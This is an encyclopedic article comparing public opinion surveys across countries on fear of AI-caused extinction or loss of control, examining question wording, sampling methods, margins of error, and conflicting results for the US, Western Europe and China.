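# Surveys across countries on fear of AI catastrophe

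## What surveys of fear about AI catastrophe ask, and whom

In these surveys, an AI catastrophe means that artificial intelligence (AI) wipes out humanity or escapes human control. Researchers who take this possibility seriously argue that companies may build systems more capable than people without knowing how to make those systems pursue the intended goals. Other researchers think a catastrophe is unlikely, or that talk of it distracts from harms AI already causes. The debate reached a wide public in the spring of 2023, when well-known scientists and company heads signed open letters about the risk, and polling organisations have since asked people in dozens of countries about it. Answers differ a great deal between countries. The reason may be that some cultures fear AI and others do not, but that is hard to judge without knowing what respondents were asked and who they were.

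Two surveys in China produced very different results. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) found that 68% of its 1,032 Chinese participants in 2021 thought strong AI, meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans in every respect, was a risk to human existence. *Survey* (Corvino and Li, 2024) found that 17% of 1,028 students at two elite Beijing universities agreed in April 2024 that AI could threaten the human race. Chinese opinion may have changed in three years, but probably not by fifty points. The surveys asked different groups about different kinds of AI, so either number would be misleading as a measure of "Chinese fear of AI".

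### Extinction, loss of control and general concern

An extinction question mentions human extinction, the destruction of humanity or a threat to human survival as a possible result of AI. A loss-of-control question is about AI acting against or beyond human control, and need not mention extinction. A general-concern question is about worry, nervousness or expected harm from AI overall, and does not mention catastrophe.

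People can consistently fear a loss of control without fearing extinction, since an AI system that nobody can stop might do great damage and still leave most people alive. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey literature, gives results from a 2023 poll of about a thousand American registered voters that covered both fears. In that poll, 70% were very or extremely concerned that AI might act against human values or intentions, and 50% that it might cause human extinction. Extinction might also happen without a loss of control, if people used AI to build a weapon. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, but the university's Brian O'Neill noted that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others.

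General concern is a still poorer substitute, because it can rank groups differently. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in mid-September 2026. A few days earlier, the London firm Public First had asked Americans how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the answers by vote in the 2024 presidential election. On both the left and the right, 17% chose "almost certainly". Including those who saw a significant or moderate risk, the totals were 72% on the left and 61% on the right, a gap of 11 points compared with 24 in the YouGov survey. Anyone who read the general question as a measure of fear of extinction would overstate the gap between the parties. Comparisons between countries carry the same risk, and pollsters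 have asked general-concern questions in the most countries.

### Six ways of asking

Pollsters use six forms of question. In a likelihood question, they ask how probable an outcome is, usually with verbal options but sometimes with a slider from 0% to 100%, as in the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*, which covers global risks over the next ten years. In a worry question, they ask how concerned or anxious a person feels. An agreement question is a statement that the respondent accepts or rejects. In a ranking question, respondents order several possible causes of human extinction or pick the most likely one. In an open-ended question, respondents name whatever comes to mind, without a list. In the sixth form, researchers ask experts for a numerical probability, such as the per cent chance that AI will cause extinction by a given date.

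The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI depends heavily on how the question is asked. In April 2023, Elsey and Moss surveyed 2,444 American adults for Rethink Priorities, an American think tank, partly to check a recent YouGov poll. YouGov had found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race, and 44% thought extinction by AI very or somewhat likely, with no date specified. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (2023), Elsey and Moss reported that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within the next fifty years, and 9% within the next ten. When asked for the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% picked AI and 42% nuclear war. Different samples and answer options may explain some of the gap between YouGov's figures and the others, but the 22%, 9% and 4% all came from the same respondents.

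None of these figures is the correct one. The 4% leaves out anyone who thinks AI is quite likely to cause extinction but nuclear war is slightly more likely to. Questions about worry are also ambiguous. Elsey and Moss point out that people who call themselves concerned may mean that the outcome is probable, that it would be terrible if it happened, or that they lie awake worrying about it. To separate these meanings, Elsey and Moss asked how much people worried about the negative effects of AI in daily life, and 72% said little or not at all. Dreksler and colleagues add that questions about worry often leave unclear whether people are concerned for themselves or for society.

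Some people who disagree with a statement about AI risk still think AI is risky. In June 2023 Rethink Priorities asked American adults about a statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* reports that, among the reasons for disagreement, 23% of respondents rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of those still thought it carried other risks. A further 7.9% thought AI was not yet a threat but might become one.

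Open-ended questions come closest to measuring salience, or how readily an issue comes to mind, as distinct from whether a person believes a claim about it. Dreksler and colleagues describe a German study that asked almost 15,000 adults to write down any AI issue that had lately concerned them. Few raised ethical matters of any kind, and those who did most often mentioned whether people can control AI, ahead of surveillance and privacy. Concern looks more common when a survey names the risk. In Britain in August and September 2023, 34% chose loss of human control when they could pick up to three of nine risks from AI. In October, 61% said they were fairly or very worried about it when a pollster asked directly.

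Numerical probabilities look more exact than they are. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the most common answer was about 1%, but the median, with half the respondents on either side, was around 15%, so a headline could truthfully report either figure. Many respondents also answer without ever having thought about the matter, and only 11% of questions in the collection of AI surveys that Dreksler and colleagues analysed offered a "don't know" option.

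### Samples and margins of error

In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in online panel is a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, usually for small rewards, from which the pollster fills quotas by characteristics such as age, sex and region. Pollsters using either method then weight the answers. If women are half of a country's adults but 40% of its respondents, each woman's answer counts 1.25 times and each man's about 0.83 times. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the pollster has measured, so it cannot help if panel members in every age group are keener on technology than people who never joined.

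The margin of error describes how far chance alone would move a result in a random sample. At the usual 95% confidence level it is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the share giving an answer and *n* the number of respondents. With 1,000 people and a share of 50%, that comes to about 3 percentage points; with 2,000, to 2.2. The difference between two countries has a wider margin than either country's own figure, about 4.4 points for two samples of 1,000, so a gap of three points between neighbours may be nothing at all. The fifty-point gap between the two Chinese surveys is far outside anything the formula would allow, which points to causes other than chance.

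The margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, so it doesn't strictly apply to opt-in panels. According to Irtafax's Ukrainian-language account, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), Public First's September poll for the news outlet Politico covered over 2,000 people in each of six countries, with a stated margin of ±2.2 points. The formula gives that margin for 2,000 random respondents, but Public First polls online, and the margin leaves out any error from who was on the panel. Dreksler and colleagues knew the sampling method of 112 studies, of which 18% used probability samples and 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments.

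The organisations that recur in cross-country surveys reach people in different ways. Pew Research Center, a non-partisan institute in Washington, recruits its American panel from randomly drawn home addresses and mostly telephones or visits people abroad. Gallup, an American company, telephones or visits about a thousand people per country for its World Poll. That poll carries the World Risk Poll, whose organisers have asked whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next twenty years. Ipsos, a French market-research company, questions members of online panels in some thirty countries. In the poorer countries, panel members tend to be more urban and educated than the population. YouGov, a British company, selects respondents from its own panel of volunteers. Public First surveys adults online, country by country. GlobeScan, a consultancy founded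 in Toronto, runs a yearly survey in about thirty countries, largely through online panels. AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, California, surveys AI researchers rather than the public. It emails people who have published at leading AI conferences and asks them for probabilities.

Much of the world is missing from this research. About 75% of the questions in the collection that Dreksler and colleagues used went only to people in the Global North, and less than 10% only to people in the Global South. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and counted 28% on the United States, 8% on China, 6% on Japan and just under 6% each on India and South Korea. Only about a tenth compared several countries. They also note that the empirical work almost never covered artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can.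 Most warnings of extinction are about this kind of AI, so the large literature on attitudes to AI contains little direct evidence on who fears catastrophe.

### Four explanations of national differences

When two countries answer an extinction question differently, the difference may be a survey artifact, meaning that it comes from how the survey was made or answered. For example, a translation may have sharpened the question, the panel may have consisted of city graduates, or respondents may tend to agree with statements or choose the middle of a scale. Comparing scores requires measurement invariance, which means that the question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in each country. In other explanations, fear itself differs. Under the income explanation, people in poorer or faster-growing countries fear AI less because they expect to gain from it. Under the exposure explanation,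 people fear AI more where they encounter more English-language warnings about it. Under the cultural explanation, the differences come from lasting values, religion or stories about machines. One prominent version, the robot-friendly culture thesis, is that Japanese religion and popular culture make people there less afraid of intelligent machines.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Survey artifact | Gaps shrink when pollsters put one carefully translated question to comparable samples; the same countries also score high or low on unrelated topics |
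| Income | Fear rises with national income and falls with growth; within a country, people who expect to gain from AI fear it less |
| Exposure | Fear is highest in English-speaking countries and among people who follow English-language news; it rises elsewhere as the warnings spread |
| Culture | Gaps last for years and remain between countries with similar incomes and similar exposure; countries with shared traditions resemble each other |

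Several of these explanations can be true at once, and they predict the same thing for the countries that pollsters survey most. The United States is rich and English-speaking and has a long tradition of films about murderous machines, so high American fear fits every explanation except the artifact and is little evidence for any one of them over the others. Other countries separate the explanations better. India is much poorer but has a large English-language press, so income predicts little fear there and exposure predicts more, at least among readers of English. Japan is rich, gets most of its news in Japanese and is the standard example of a robot-friendly culture. Based on income alone, its people should be about as afraid as Americans. If they are less afraid, exposure, culture or both could be the reason. Telling the two apart requires data on how fear changes over time, because warnings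 can spread into another language within a few months, while lasting values, by definition, change more slowly.

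## Extinction questions put to several countries at once

Comparing countries on fear of AI catastrophe requires asking the same question in each at about the same time. Public First came closest with its September 2026 poll for Politico, which asked people in six Western countries how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Pollsters who covered Asia, Africa and Latin America asked about milder concerns, such as a rogue program causing problems or the dangers of AI in general. Their country rankings differ, most sharply on China.

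### Six Western countries in September 2026

Public First questioned more than 2,000 adults online in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain between 13 and 15 September. Respondents could say that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, that the risk was significant, moderate or very low, or that they saw no risk. Press accounts of the poll give no time frame for these options, so people who chose the same answer could have been thinking of the next ten years or the next thousand.

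In every country, 55% to 65% saw at least a moderate risk. According to topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), a Greek version of Politico's article, the share was nearly two-thirds in the United States, France, Britain and Canada, and over half in Germany and Spain. Between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or saw none. With samples of this size, two countries could differ by about three points by chance. The ten-point gap between the highest and lowest countries is probably too large to be chance, but the order of the top four could be.

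Americans stood out mainly in how many gave the most extreme answer. Their total of 63%, which Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* also reports, was about the same as in France, Britain and Canada. But 17% of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries. If that average weights each country equally, the other five average about 11%. The share who called the risk moderate was 26% both in the United States and on average. Whether Americans look unusually afraid therefore depends on which answers count as fear.

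The word "moderate" also makes the totals hard to interpret. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may well call that a moderate risk, because the outcome would be so bad, but not call it moderately likely. This may partly explain why these totals are so much higher than the 22% of Americans who told Elsey and Moss in 2023 that extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within fifty years. The Romanian news site Digi24 mentions a widely discussed estimate by an Anthropic employee that the chance of AI destroying humanity was above 10%. A respondent who believed that figure could have picked "moderate" or "significant" while still expecting humanity to survive, so the 63% is a poor measure of how many Americans expect a catastrophe. The numbers are much lower still in a ranking question. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*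 reports that only 9% to 16% of people in nine Western countries put robots or AI among the three most likely causes of extinction.

Public First also asked whether AI was already good enough that development should pause to reduce the risks, or whether development should continue in order to bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, and between 31% and 40% wanted development to continue. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity but only 48% chose a pause, so at least 15% saw such a risk without choosing one. Some of them were probably among the 22% who had no opinion. Asked to choose between safety and staying ahead, 53% of people in Britain and Canada chose safety, even if their country might fall behind others in AI.

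Some divisions inside the United States were as wide as those between countries. Blaze Media reports that 58% of left-wing American voters and 44% of right-wing ones wanted a pause, a gap of 14 points, compared with 6 between Britain and Germany. On the extinction question, the American left and right differed by 11 points, about the same as the gap between the highest and lowest countries. In Canada and Europe, caution about AI was largely shared across parties. Any explanation of the national differences based on a shared American culture would also have to account for the split within the United States.

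Some news outlets made the results look stronger than they were. Digi24 wrote that a majority of adults in the six countries wanted a pause, although support for one reached 50% only in Britain. topontiki.gr correctly reported relative majorities, meaning that more people wanted a pause than wanted to continue. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a reprint from the Turkish news agency Anadolu, rounded the American 63% up to "about two-thirds".

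### The week of the interviews

Public First did its interviews just after several current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, had warned that AI could kill everyone, and after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development. The survey asked whether staff at AI laboratories really believed that AI would kill everyone or were saying so to promote their products. Adults in all six countries leaned towards thinking the staff sincere, though in the United States Trump voters were more inclined than Harris voters to suspect marketing.

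The news of that week may have raised fear in all six countries, so the 55% to 65% might not last. The news is a weaker explanation for the differences between countries, because Public First interviewed everyone over the same three days, but it could account for some of them if, say, British newspapers gave the warnings more space than German ones. Politico's article presented the poll as a sign that panic about AI had spread from Silicon Valley to the rest of the West. That may be true, but a single round of interviews cannot show it without earlier answers to the same question in the same countries.

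Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American organisation, was more sceptical. He told Politico he thinks the poll fits a familiar pattern of panic about new technology, in which people have felt few harms but fear many in future. He pointed out that in every country except Spain, a third or more of respondents rarely or never used AI. He said most people had heard frightening stories about AI without having felt its benefits, and he expects their fear to ease as they gain experience with it.

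If Chilson is right, people should fear AI less in countries where more of them use it. Spain fits, since it had fewer people who rarely or never used AI and was one of the two countries with lower totals on the extinction question. Germany also had a lower total, but at least a third of Germans rarely or never used AI. Six countries are too few to settle this, and comparing users with non-users within each country would be a much better test. Even that would not fully show whether using AI reduces fear, because people who are frightened of AI may avoid it.

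Public First's sampling also matters. *New Polling for POLITICO* (Walkden, 2026) describes a British poll that the firm ran for Politico a month earlier, weighted by region, social grade and "interlocking" age and gender. Interlocking means setting a target for each combination, such as women aged 18 to 24, instead of separate targets for women and for young people. These weights would not correct for a panel keener on technology than the public. If the September panel was keener, and Chilson is right about use and fear, the true share of frightened people would be somewhat higher than the poll's.

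### Wider surveys, milder questions

Results from an extinction question put to several Asian, African or Latin American countries in 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and such a poll may not exist. The best-known reviews are of little help. Dreksler and colleagues concentrated on North America and Europe, above all the United States and Britain, and warned against generalising their findings to other regions. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers opinion in more than thirty countries, but its chapter on the subject opens with optimism about AI and trust in governments to regulate it. Southeast Asians are consistently the most optimistic, while North Americans and Europeans are less so.

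Among questions asked across a wide range of countries, the closest to catastrophe comes from Ipsos. In its predictions survey for 2023, Ipsos asked 24,471 adults in 34 countries whether a rogue AI program was likely to cause problems around the world that year. An average of 27% per country thought so, according to the World Economic Forum's *Here's which countries are fearful of AI* (2023), with much higher shares in India, Indonesia and China. The result was almost the same as the year before. The average weights every country equally, whatever its population, so 27% is not an estimate for the 34 populations combined.

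This question is a weak measure of fear about losing control of AI. "Problems" could mean a power cut or a flood of fake messages as easily as the end of human control. Respondents also had to think the problems likely within a single year, so someone terrified of what AI might do in the 2040s could answer no. Ipsos did its interviews before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and the open letters that followed, so fear of a rogue AI was already above average in three large Asian countries before that spring's warnings reached a wide public. This is evidence against the view that the warnings created the fear. However, Ipsos mostly reached urban, educated panel members in India and Indonesia, who were probably more likely than their compatriots to read about AI in English.

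GlobeScan's survey is more recent and covers more of the world, but its question is about AI's dangers in general. In July and August 2025, GlobeScan interviewed 31,960 people online in 33 markets. Respondents rated each item on a list of "possible global problems", including "The dangers of artificial intelligence", as very serious, somewhat serious, not very serious or not at all serious. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the answers of Generation Z, born from about the late 1990s. The share calling the dangers very serious was highest in India and the United States, at 40%, followed by Indonesia and South Africa at 39% and Kenya and Australia at 34%. It was lowest in Thailand and Japan, at 12%, and China and Italy, at 13%.

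The small differences in this ranking mean little. The survey had about 970 respondents per market, of whom Generation Z would have been a minority. If a fifth of them belonged to it, each figure would come from about 200 people, with a margin of error of about 7 points for a result of 40% and 5 points for one of 13%. On that assumption, Germany's 24% and France's 18% are too close to separate, but the 27-point gap between China and the United States is far too large to be due to chance.

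GlobeScan explains its results mostly in economic terms. It links young people's concern to jobs, opportunity and who will gain from AI, and mentions the American graduates who booed Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, at a ceremony in Arizona. But respondents might call the dangers very serious because they cannot find a first job, fear extinction or worry about fake videos.

Public First's larger survey was even less directly about catastrophe. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and Politico published the results in June 2026. The rich countries were the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Poland, Japan and Singapore, and the emerging economies were Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam, but not China. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third of respondents ranked the development of AI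 among their main concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The most common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and the loss of human control over advanced systems, and many people described AI that "takes control".

This is evidence that non-specialists also fear losing control of AI. However, the result combines all 15 countries, so it does not show whether Nigerians and Canadians share the fear equally. Loss of control does not seem to have been Americans' top concern, since *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) lists misinformation, deepfakes and lost jobs as their main worries.

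The country ranking from this survey comes from a question about whether AI would make society better or worse. The United States and Canada were the most negative on balance, followed by France, Britain and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, followed by Vietnam, India and Brazil. Dahlkamp reports that in 2024, 39% of Americans expected AI to improve society and 34% expected it to make society worse. By 2026 the figures were 31% and 40%. Opinion worsened most sharply among Americans aged 18 to 24, whose balance went from 4 points in favour to 13 points against in a single year.

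### Where the rankings disagree

The table compares selected countries across the four surveys. A dash in the first results column means the World Economic Forum's account of the Ipsos survey gives no separate result for that country.

| Country | Rogue AI likely to cause problems in 2023, adults | Dangers of AI "very serious", Generation Z, 2025 | AI's effect on society, adults, 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, adults, September 2026 |
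|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Well above the 27% average | 13% | Not asked | Not asked |
| India | Well above average | 40% | Among the most positive | Not asked |
| Indonesia | Well above average | 39% | Between the extremes | Not asked |
| Japan | – | 12% | Between the extremes | Not asked |
| Nigeria | – | 28% | Most positive | Not asked |
| United States | – | 40% | Most negative, with Canada | 63% |
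| Canada | – | 27% | Most negative, with the United States | Nearly two-thirds |
| Britain | – | 30% | Negative | Nearly two-thirds |
| France | – | 18% | Negative | Nearly two-thirds |
| Germany | – | 24% | Negative | Over half |
| Spain | – | 20% | Not asked | Over half |

Indians were among the most likely to expect trouble from a rogue program and to call AI's dangers very serious, but also among the most likely to expect AI to improve society. These results are probably consistent, since people can expect benefits from AI and still worry about its dangers. Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026), the New Zealand edition of a 32-country survey, reports that on average 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it, so at least 8% must have been both. India and the United States are level at 40% in GlobeScan's ranking but far apart on what AI will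 do for society. A survey that asked only about benefits would have made Indians look among the least worried people in the world.

The French results are harder to explain. Young French people were less than half as likely as young Americans to call the dangers of AI very serious in 2025, but a year later French adults were about as likely as American adults to see at least a moderate risk to humanity. French opinion may have changed in between, or older French people may be more worried than younger ones. Americans may also choose the strongest option more readily. GlobeScan counted only "very serious" answers, leaving out people who thought the dangers somewhat serious, and Americans were also unusually likely to choose the top answer in Public First's September poll. If this tendency explains much of the gap, GlobeScan's ranking exaggerates how much more worried Americans are than the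 French.

The results for China contradict each other most directly. In the Ipsos survey, the Chinese were among the most likely to expect a rogue AI to cause problems, but in GlobeScan's they were near the bottom, joint thirtieth of 33. Differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. A Chinese respondent who thinks AI is advancing fast might expect some program to go wrong within the year and still consider climate change or war a far more serious problem. Online panels in China may also lean towards technology enthusiasts, but Ipsos and GlobeScan both interviewed online, so that alone would not explain the difference.

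Time and age could also explain the difference, but these surveys don't separate their effects. Ipsos questioned adults of all ages before the spring of 2023, while GlobeScan's 13% is for young people in the summer of 2025. Time and age could also explain the gap between Zeng and Sun's result and Corvino and Li's, since those surveys were three years apart and the later one covered only students. Chinese concern may have fallen as AI became part of daily life, or young Chinese people may worry less than their elders. GlobeScan could check the second possibility because it interviewed older Chinese adults in the same weeks. If their figure was also near 13%, age would not be the reason.

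## China: students, scholars and the general public

The two Chinese surveys with the most direct questions about catastrophe had little in common apart from the country, and neither used a probability sample. In Zeng and Sun's survey, 68% of participants saw strong AI as a risk to human existence. These participants were largely scientists and people who had received a link from the research team. In Corvino and Li's survey of students at two universities, 17% thought AI could threaten the human race. Participants' other answers show what they meant by a risk, and so help explain how both results can be right.

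### Strong AI before the chatbots

Zeng and Sun collected answers between 18 May and 14 July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. They posted an open questionnaire online and shared it on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, through their own feeds and groups of friends. Professional bodies such as the China Computer Federation invited 63 holders of academic honours to take part. AI researchers and developers made up 29% of the participants, people in other natural sciences 27%, scholars in the humanities and social sciences 5%, and people in other professions the rest.

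Zeng Yi is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) by MIRI, an American institute that warns of extinction by AI, he later signed both the 2023 open letter calling for a pause and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. People who get a questionnaire from such a researcher's contacts and fill it in are probably more interested in strong AI than most Chinese people. The 68% is therefore weak evidence of opinion in China as a whole.

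The honoured scholars were slightly more likely than the whole group to see a risk to human existence, at 72.13% (44 of 61 people) against 68.41%. A random sample of 61 would have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference is not meaningful. A more telling result is that participants outside AI were more certain of the risk than those working in it.

Even so, about 77% of participants thought strong AI should be developed, and about 69% thought it could live in harmony with humans. If nearly everyone answered each question, at least 45% must have seen a risk to human existence and favoured development anyway, since 68 and 77 add up to 145. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% saw the risk and thought harmony possible. So a "yes" to the risk question can't have meant that strong AI would probably destroy humanity. Someone who put the chance at 2% could have said yes and still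 reasonably favoured development, if the benefits seemed large enough.

Zeng and Sun also asked people to write down what risks strong AI posed. The most common answer was that humans would not be able to control it, and some participants also mentioned the destruction of humanity, enslavement or rule by machines. Others wrote about unemployment and a wider gap between rich and poor. Among the honoured scholars, reasons for seeing AI as a threat included the lack of any trustworthy guarantee, its competition with humans for resources and its unlimited lifespan. These answers are better evidence of real concern than a ticked box, although the questionnaire also asked about existential risk, which may have suggested the idea to participants.

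Few of them thought the danger was close. Asked which animal's level AI could reach by 2030, about 5% of the honoured scholars picked humans, and 21% thought it would get no further than a fruit fly. The date participants chose most often for strong AI was 2050, followed by "after 2120". Corvino and Li wrongly report that around 90% of Zeng and Sun's participants expected strong AI only after 2120. The original figure, 89.08%, includes everybody who chose any date, from the earliest option to "after 2120". The mistake is partly due to loose wording in the list of findings at the top of Zeng and Sun's report.

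The dates also need some caution, because only about three-quarters of the participants thought strong AI was achievable, yet 89% picked a date for it. Some who chose "after 2120" may have meant never.

### Two surveys about a pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Two research centres directed by Zeng immediately put an anonymous questionnaire online. They were the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI) and CAIEG, which works on AI ethics and governance at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By 4 April, 566 people from most Chinese provinces had answered. A year later Corvino and Li also asked their students about a six-month pause, and compared the answers with American polls.

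| Group | For a pause | Against | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese volunteers, CLAI and CAIEG, 2023 | 33% | 31% | 30% thought a pause would not work |
| Tsinghua and Peking students, Corvino and Li, 2024 | 35% | 43% | 21% neutral or unsure |
| American adults, Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| American adults, YouGov, 2023 | 58–61% | 19–23% | 16–23% |

The 33% in the first row combines the 27.39% who wanted a pause on systems beyond GPT-4, as the letter proposed, and the 5.65% who wanted a pause on all large models (CLAI and CAIEG, *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”*, 2023).

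Support for a pause was about a third in both Chinese groups and half or more among Americans. These figures don't measure how many people are afraid, because someone who was very afraid of AI could still have answered that a pause "would not work". The Chinese volunteers could choose that answer but the students could not, so some students who opposed a pause may have done so because they thought it would not work. People who favoured a pause wrote about loss of control, threats to human existence, future enslavement and the destruction of the world. Among the others, some thought that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, some that the call for a pause was "just a show", and some that large models were overrated and the worries therefore pointless.

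Nearly 91% of the volunteers wanted an ethics, safety and governance framework to be mandatory for every large model used in social services, including 83% of those who did not support the pause. Practitioners who worked on large models were the most opposed to a pause, at 46%, but 81% of them wanted the mandatory framework. The question was easy to agree with because it mentioned no drawbacks or particular rules. The volunteers were also unusual. In early April 2023, 92% had already heard of giant AI models, and 86% expected such models to be good for society.

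The students had much the same preference. In the body of Corvino and Li's article, 85.3% agreed that the Chinese government should regulate AI, and 60.7% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The article's summary gives these figures as 31% and 7%, which are evidently misprints. Students who gave both answers almost certainly see some danger in AI.

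### What the Beijing students feared

Corvino and Li ran their survey from 18 to 20 April 2024 on Treehole, a pair of online forums, one for each university, open only to current students. They paid each respondent a random sum between 3 and 20 yuan (at most about $2.80). Paying through WeChat may have led some respondents to avoid unwelcome answers, though most of the questions were not political. About 60% of the respondents were men, in line with Corvino and Li's estimate for the two universities. The men were somewhat more optimistic about AI than the women.

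On the extinction question, 17.32% agreed that AI could pose such a threat, 63.71% disagreed and 18.97% were neutral or unsure. Corvino and Li compare these figures with the 44% of Americans in YouGov's 2023 poll who thought extinction by AI likely, and conclude that leading Chinese students are less worried about extinction than people in Europe and the United States. They are probably right about the direction, but the 27-point gap doesn't measure the size of the difference. The English wording of their question is about how worried people are, their results are shares who agree, and the YouGov figure is about likelihood. They also compared students at the two most selective universities in China with American adults of all ages and levels of education, when American students at comparable universities would have been a fairer match.

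Corvino and Li also asked the students a question from Rethink Priorities about how much they worry in daily life about the effects of AI. Some 31% were concerned and 49% were not. Among the American adults, 72% had worried little or not at all, so at most 28% worried more than that. The comparison is rough because the students could also choose a neutral answer, but it gives no sign that they worried less than the Americans in daily life, although they were calmer about extinction.

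The answers to two ranking questions in the same survey seem to contradict each other. Misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from what people intended) ranked last as a cause of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics, with the fewest first-choice votes and the lowest total score. But among the risks posed by AI, existential risk came second in first-choice votes, behind surveillance and loss of privacy, which 26.64% put first.

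The two results are compatible because the lists contain different concerns. In the first, students weighed AI against nuclear weapons, which already exist. In the second, they ranked existential risk against misinformation, inequality, political tension, bias and the welfare of AI systems. A student who thinks extinction by AI very unlikely may still put it first because nothing else on that list would be as bad. When Corvino and Li also counted lower preferences, existential risk fell to third, behind misinformation, as would happen if a minority of students cared a great deal about it and many others placed it low.

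### How 68% and 17% can both be right

Zeng and Sun asked whether strong AI poses an existential risk, so a participant could say yes while believing that nobody would ever build it. Corvino and Li asked whether machines with AI could eventually threaten the human race. To agree, a student had to accept both that AI would one day be powerful enough to be a threat and that such AI might turn against people or escape their control.

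Half of the students agreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans, and 33% disagreed. Even if all of the 17.32% who saw a threat were in the half that agreed, they would make up only 35% of it. The conditional wording by itself can therefore explain a rise to 35% at most, which is about half of 68%. At least about a third of all the students expected AI to become smarter than humans but did not agree that it could threaten them.

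The neutral option explains some more of the gap. Zeng and Sun report only whether people see the risk or not, whereas nearly a fifth of the students were neutral. If all the neutral students had said yes, and everyone who said yes belonged to the half who expected smarter machines, 73% of that half would see the risk, which is more than Zeng and Sun found. It is implausible that both assumptions hold. If half of the neutral students had said yes, and four-fifths of everyone who said yes belonged to that half, the share would be about 43%. This is a guess, but it suggests that the form of the question accounts for a good part of the gap and leaves perhaps 25 points for other causes.

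Differences between the samples could account for many of those points. Zeng and Sun's volunteers chose to answer a questionnaire about strong AI, while Corvino and Li's students were paid and came across the survey on a campus forum. Technical background probably matters too. Zeng and Sun found that AI specialists were less convinced of the risk, and Corvino and Li found that students at Tsinghua, the more scientific of the two universities, were less inclined to think AI would surpass human intelligence. Students like these may already have been more sceptical in 2021 than the mix of professions in the earlier survey.

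The effect of the time between the surveys is the hardest to judge. In 2021 participants had to imagine strong AI, but by 2024 students were using AI tools for their coursework, which may have made the word "AI" sound less menacing. The systems had also become far more capable, which might have frightened people. Support for a pause was almost the same in 2023 and 2024, which is slight evidence against a large change in that year, but different people answered each time. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' surveys of the Chinese public in 2019 and 2023 are better suited to tracking change over time. Translation may also have added a little to the difference between the surveys, since Corvino and Li had to replace some English technical terms with looser Chinese ones.

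### The general public since 2024

Recent figures for the general public come mostly from questions about general concern over AI, and they make China look like one of the least worried countries in the world. Qian's *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Actualno.com's *Защо Китай не се притеснява от AI апокалипсис?* (2026), a Bulgarian version of a CNN report, adds that 83% of Chinese respondents and 33% of Americans told Ipsos they found AI products exciting.

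Chinese optimism about AI does not extend to work. S&P Global's *Consumers in Asia-Pacific and the US fear AI-related job losses* (2026) reports that about half of adults online in China agree that AI might replace their jobs. About half in the United States agree too, although the two countries are 40 points apart on the benefits of AI. Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company Tencent, surveyed more than 3,000 Chinese internet users, and ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* reports that nearly 80% feared AI would devalue their professional skills.

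Qian attributes this to the mass layoffs of the 1990s. More than 24 million people had lost their jobs in state enterprises by the end of 1999. She argues that Chinese society learned from this to treat adaptation as the only permissible response to disruption, and that outsiders mistake this adaptation for enthusiasm. Ma Yong, a 45-year-old packaging designer quoted in The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026), sounds like the people she describes. He says that he is worried, and that the only way is to keep learning to use AI. Qian's argument is a good reason not to infer from Chinese optimism that people are unafraid, but her evidence concerns jobs and does not show that many Chinese people privately fear extinction.

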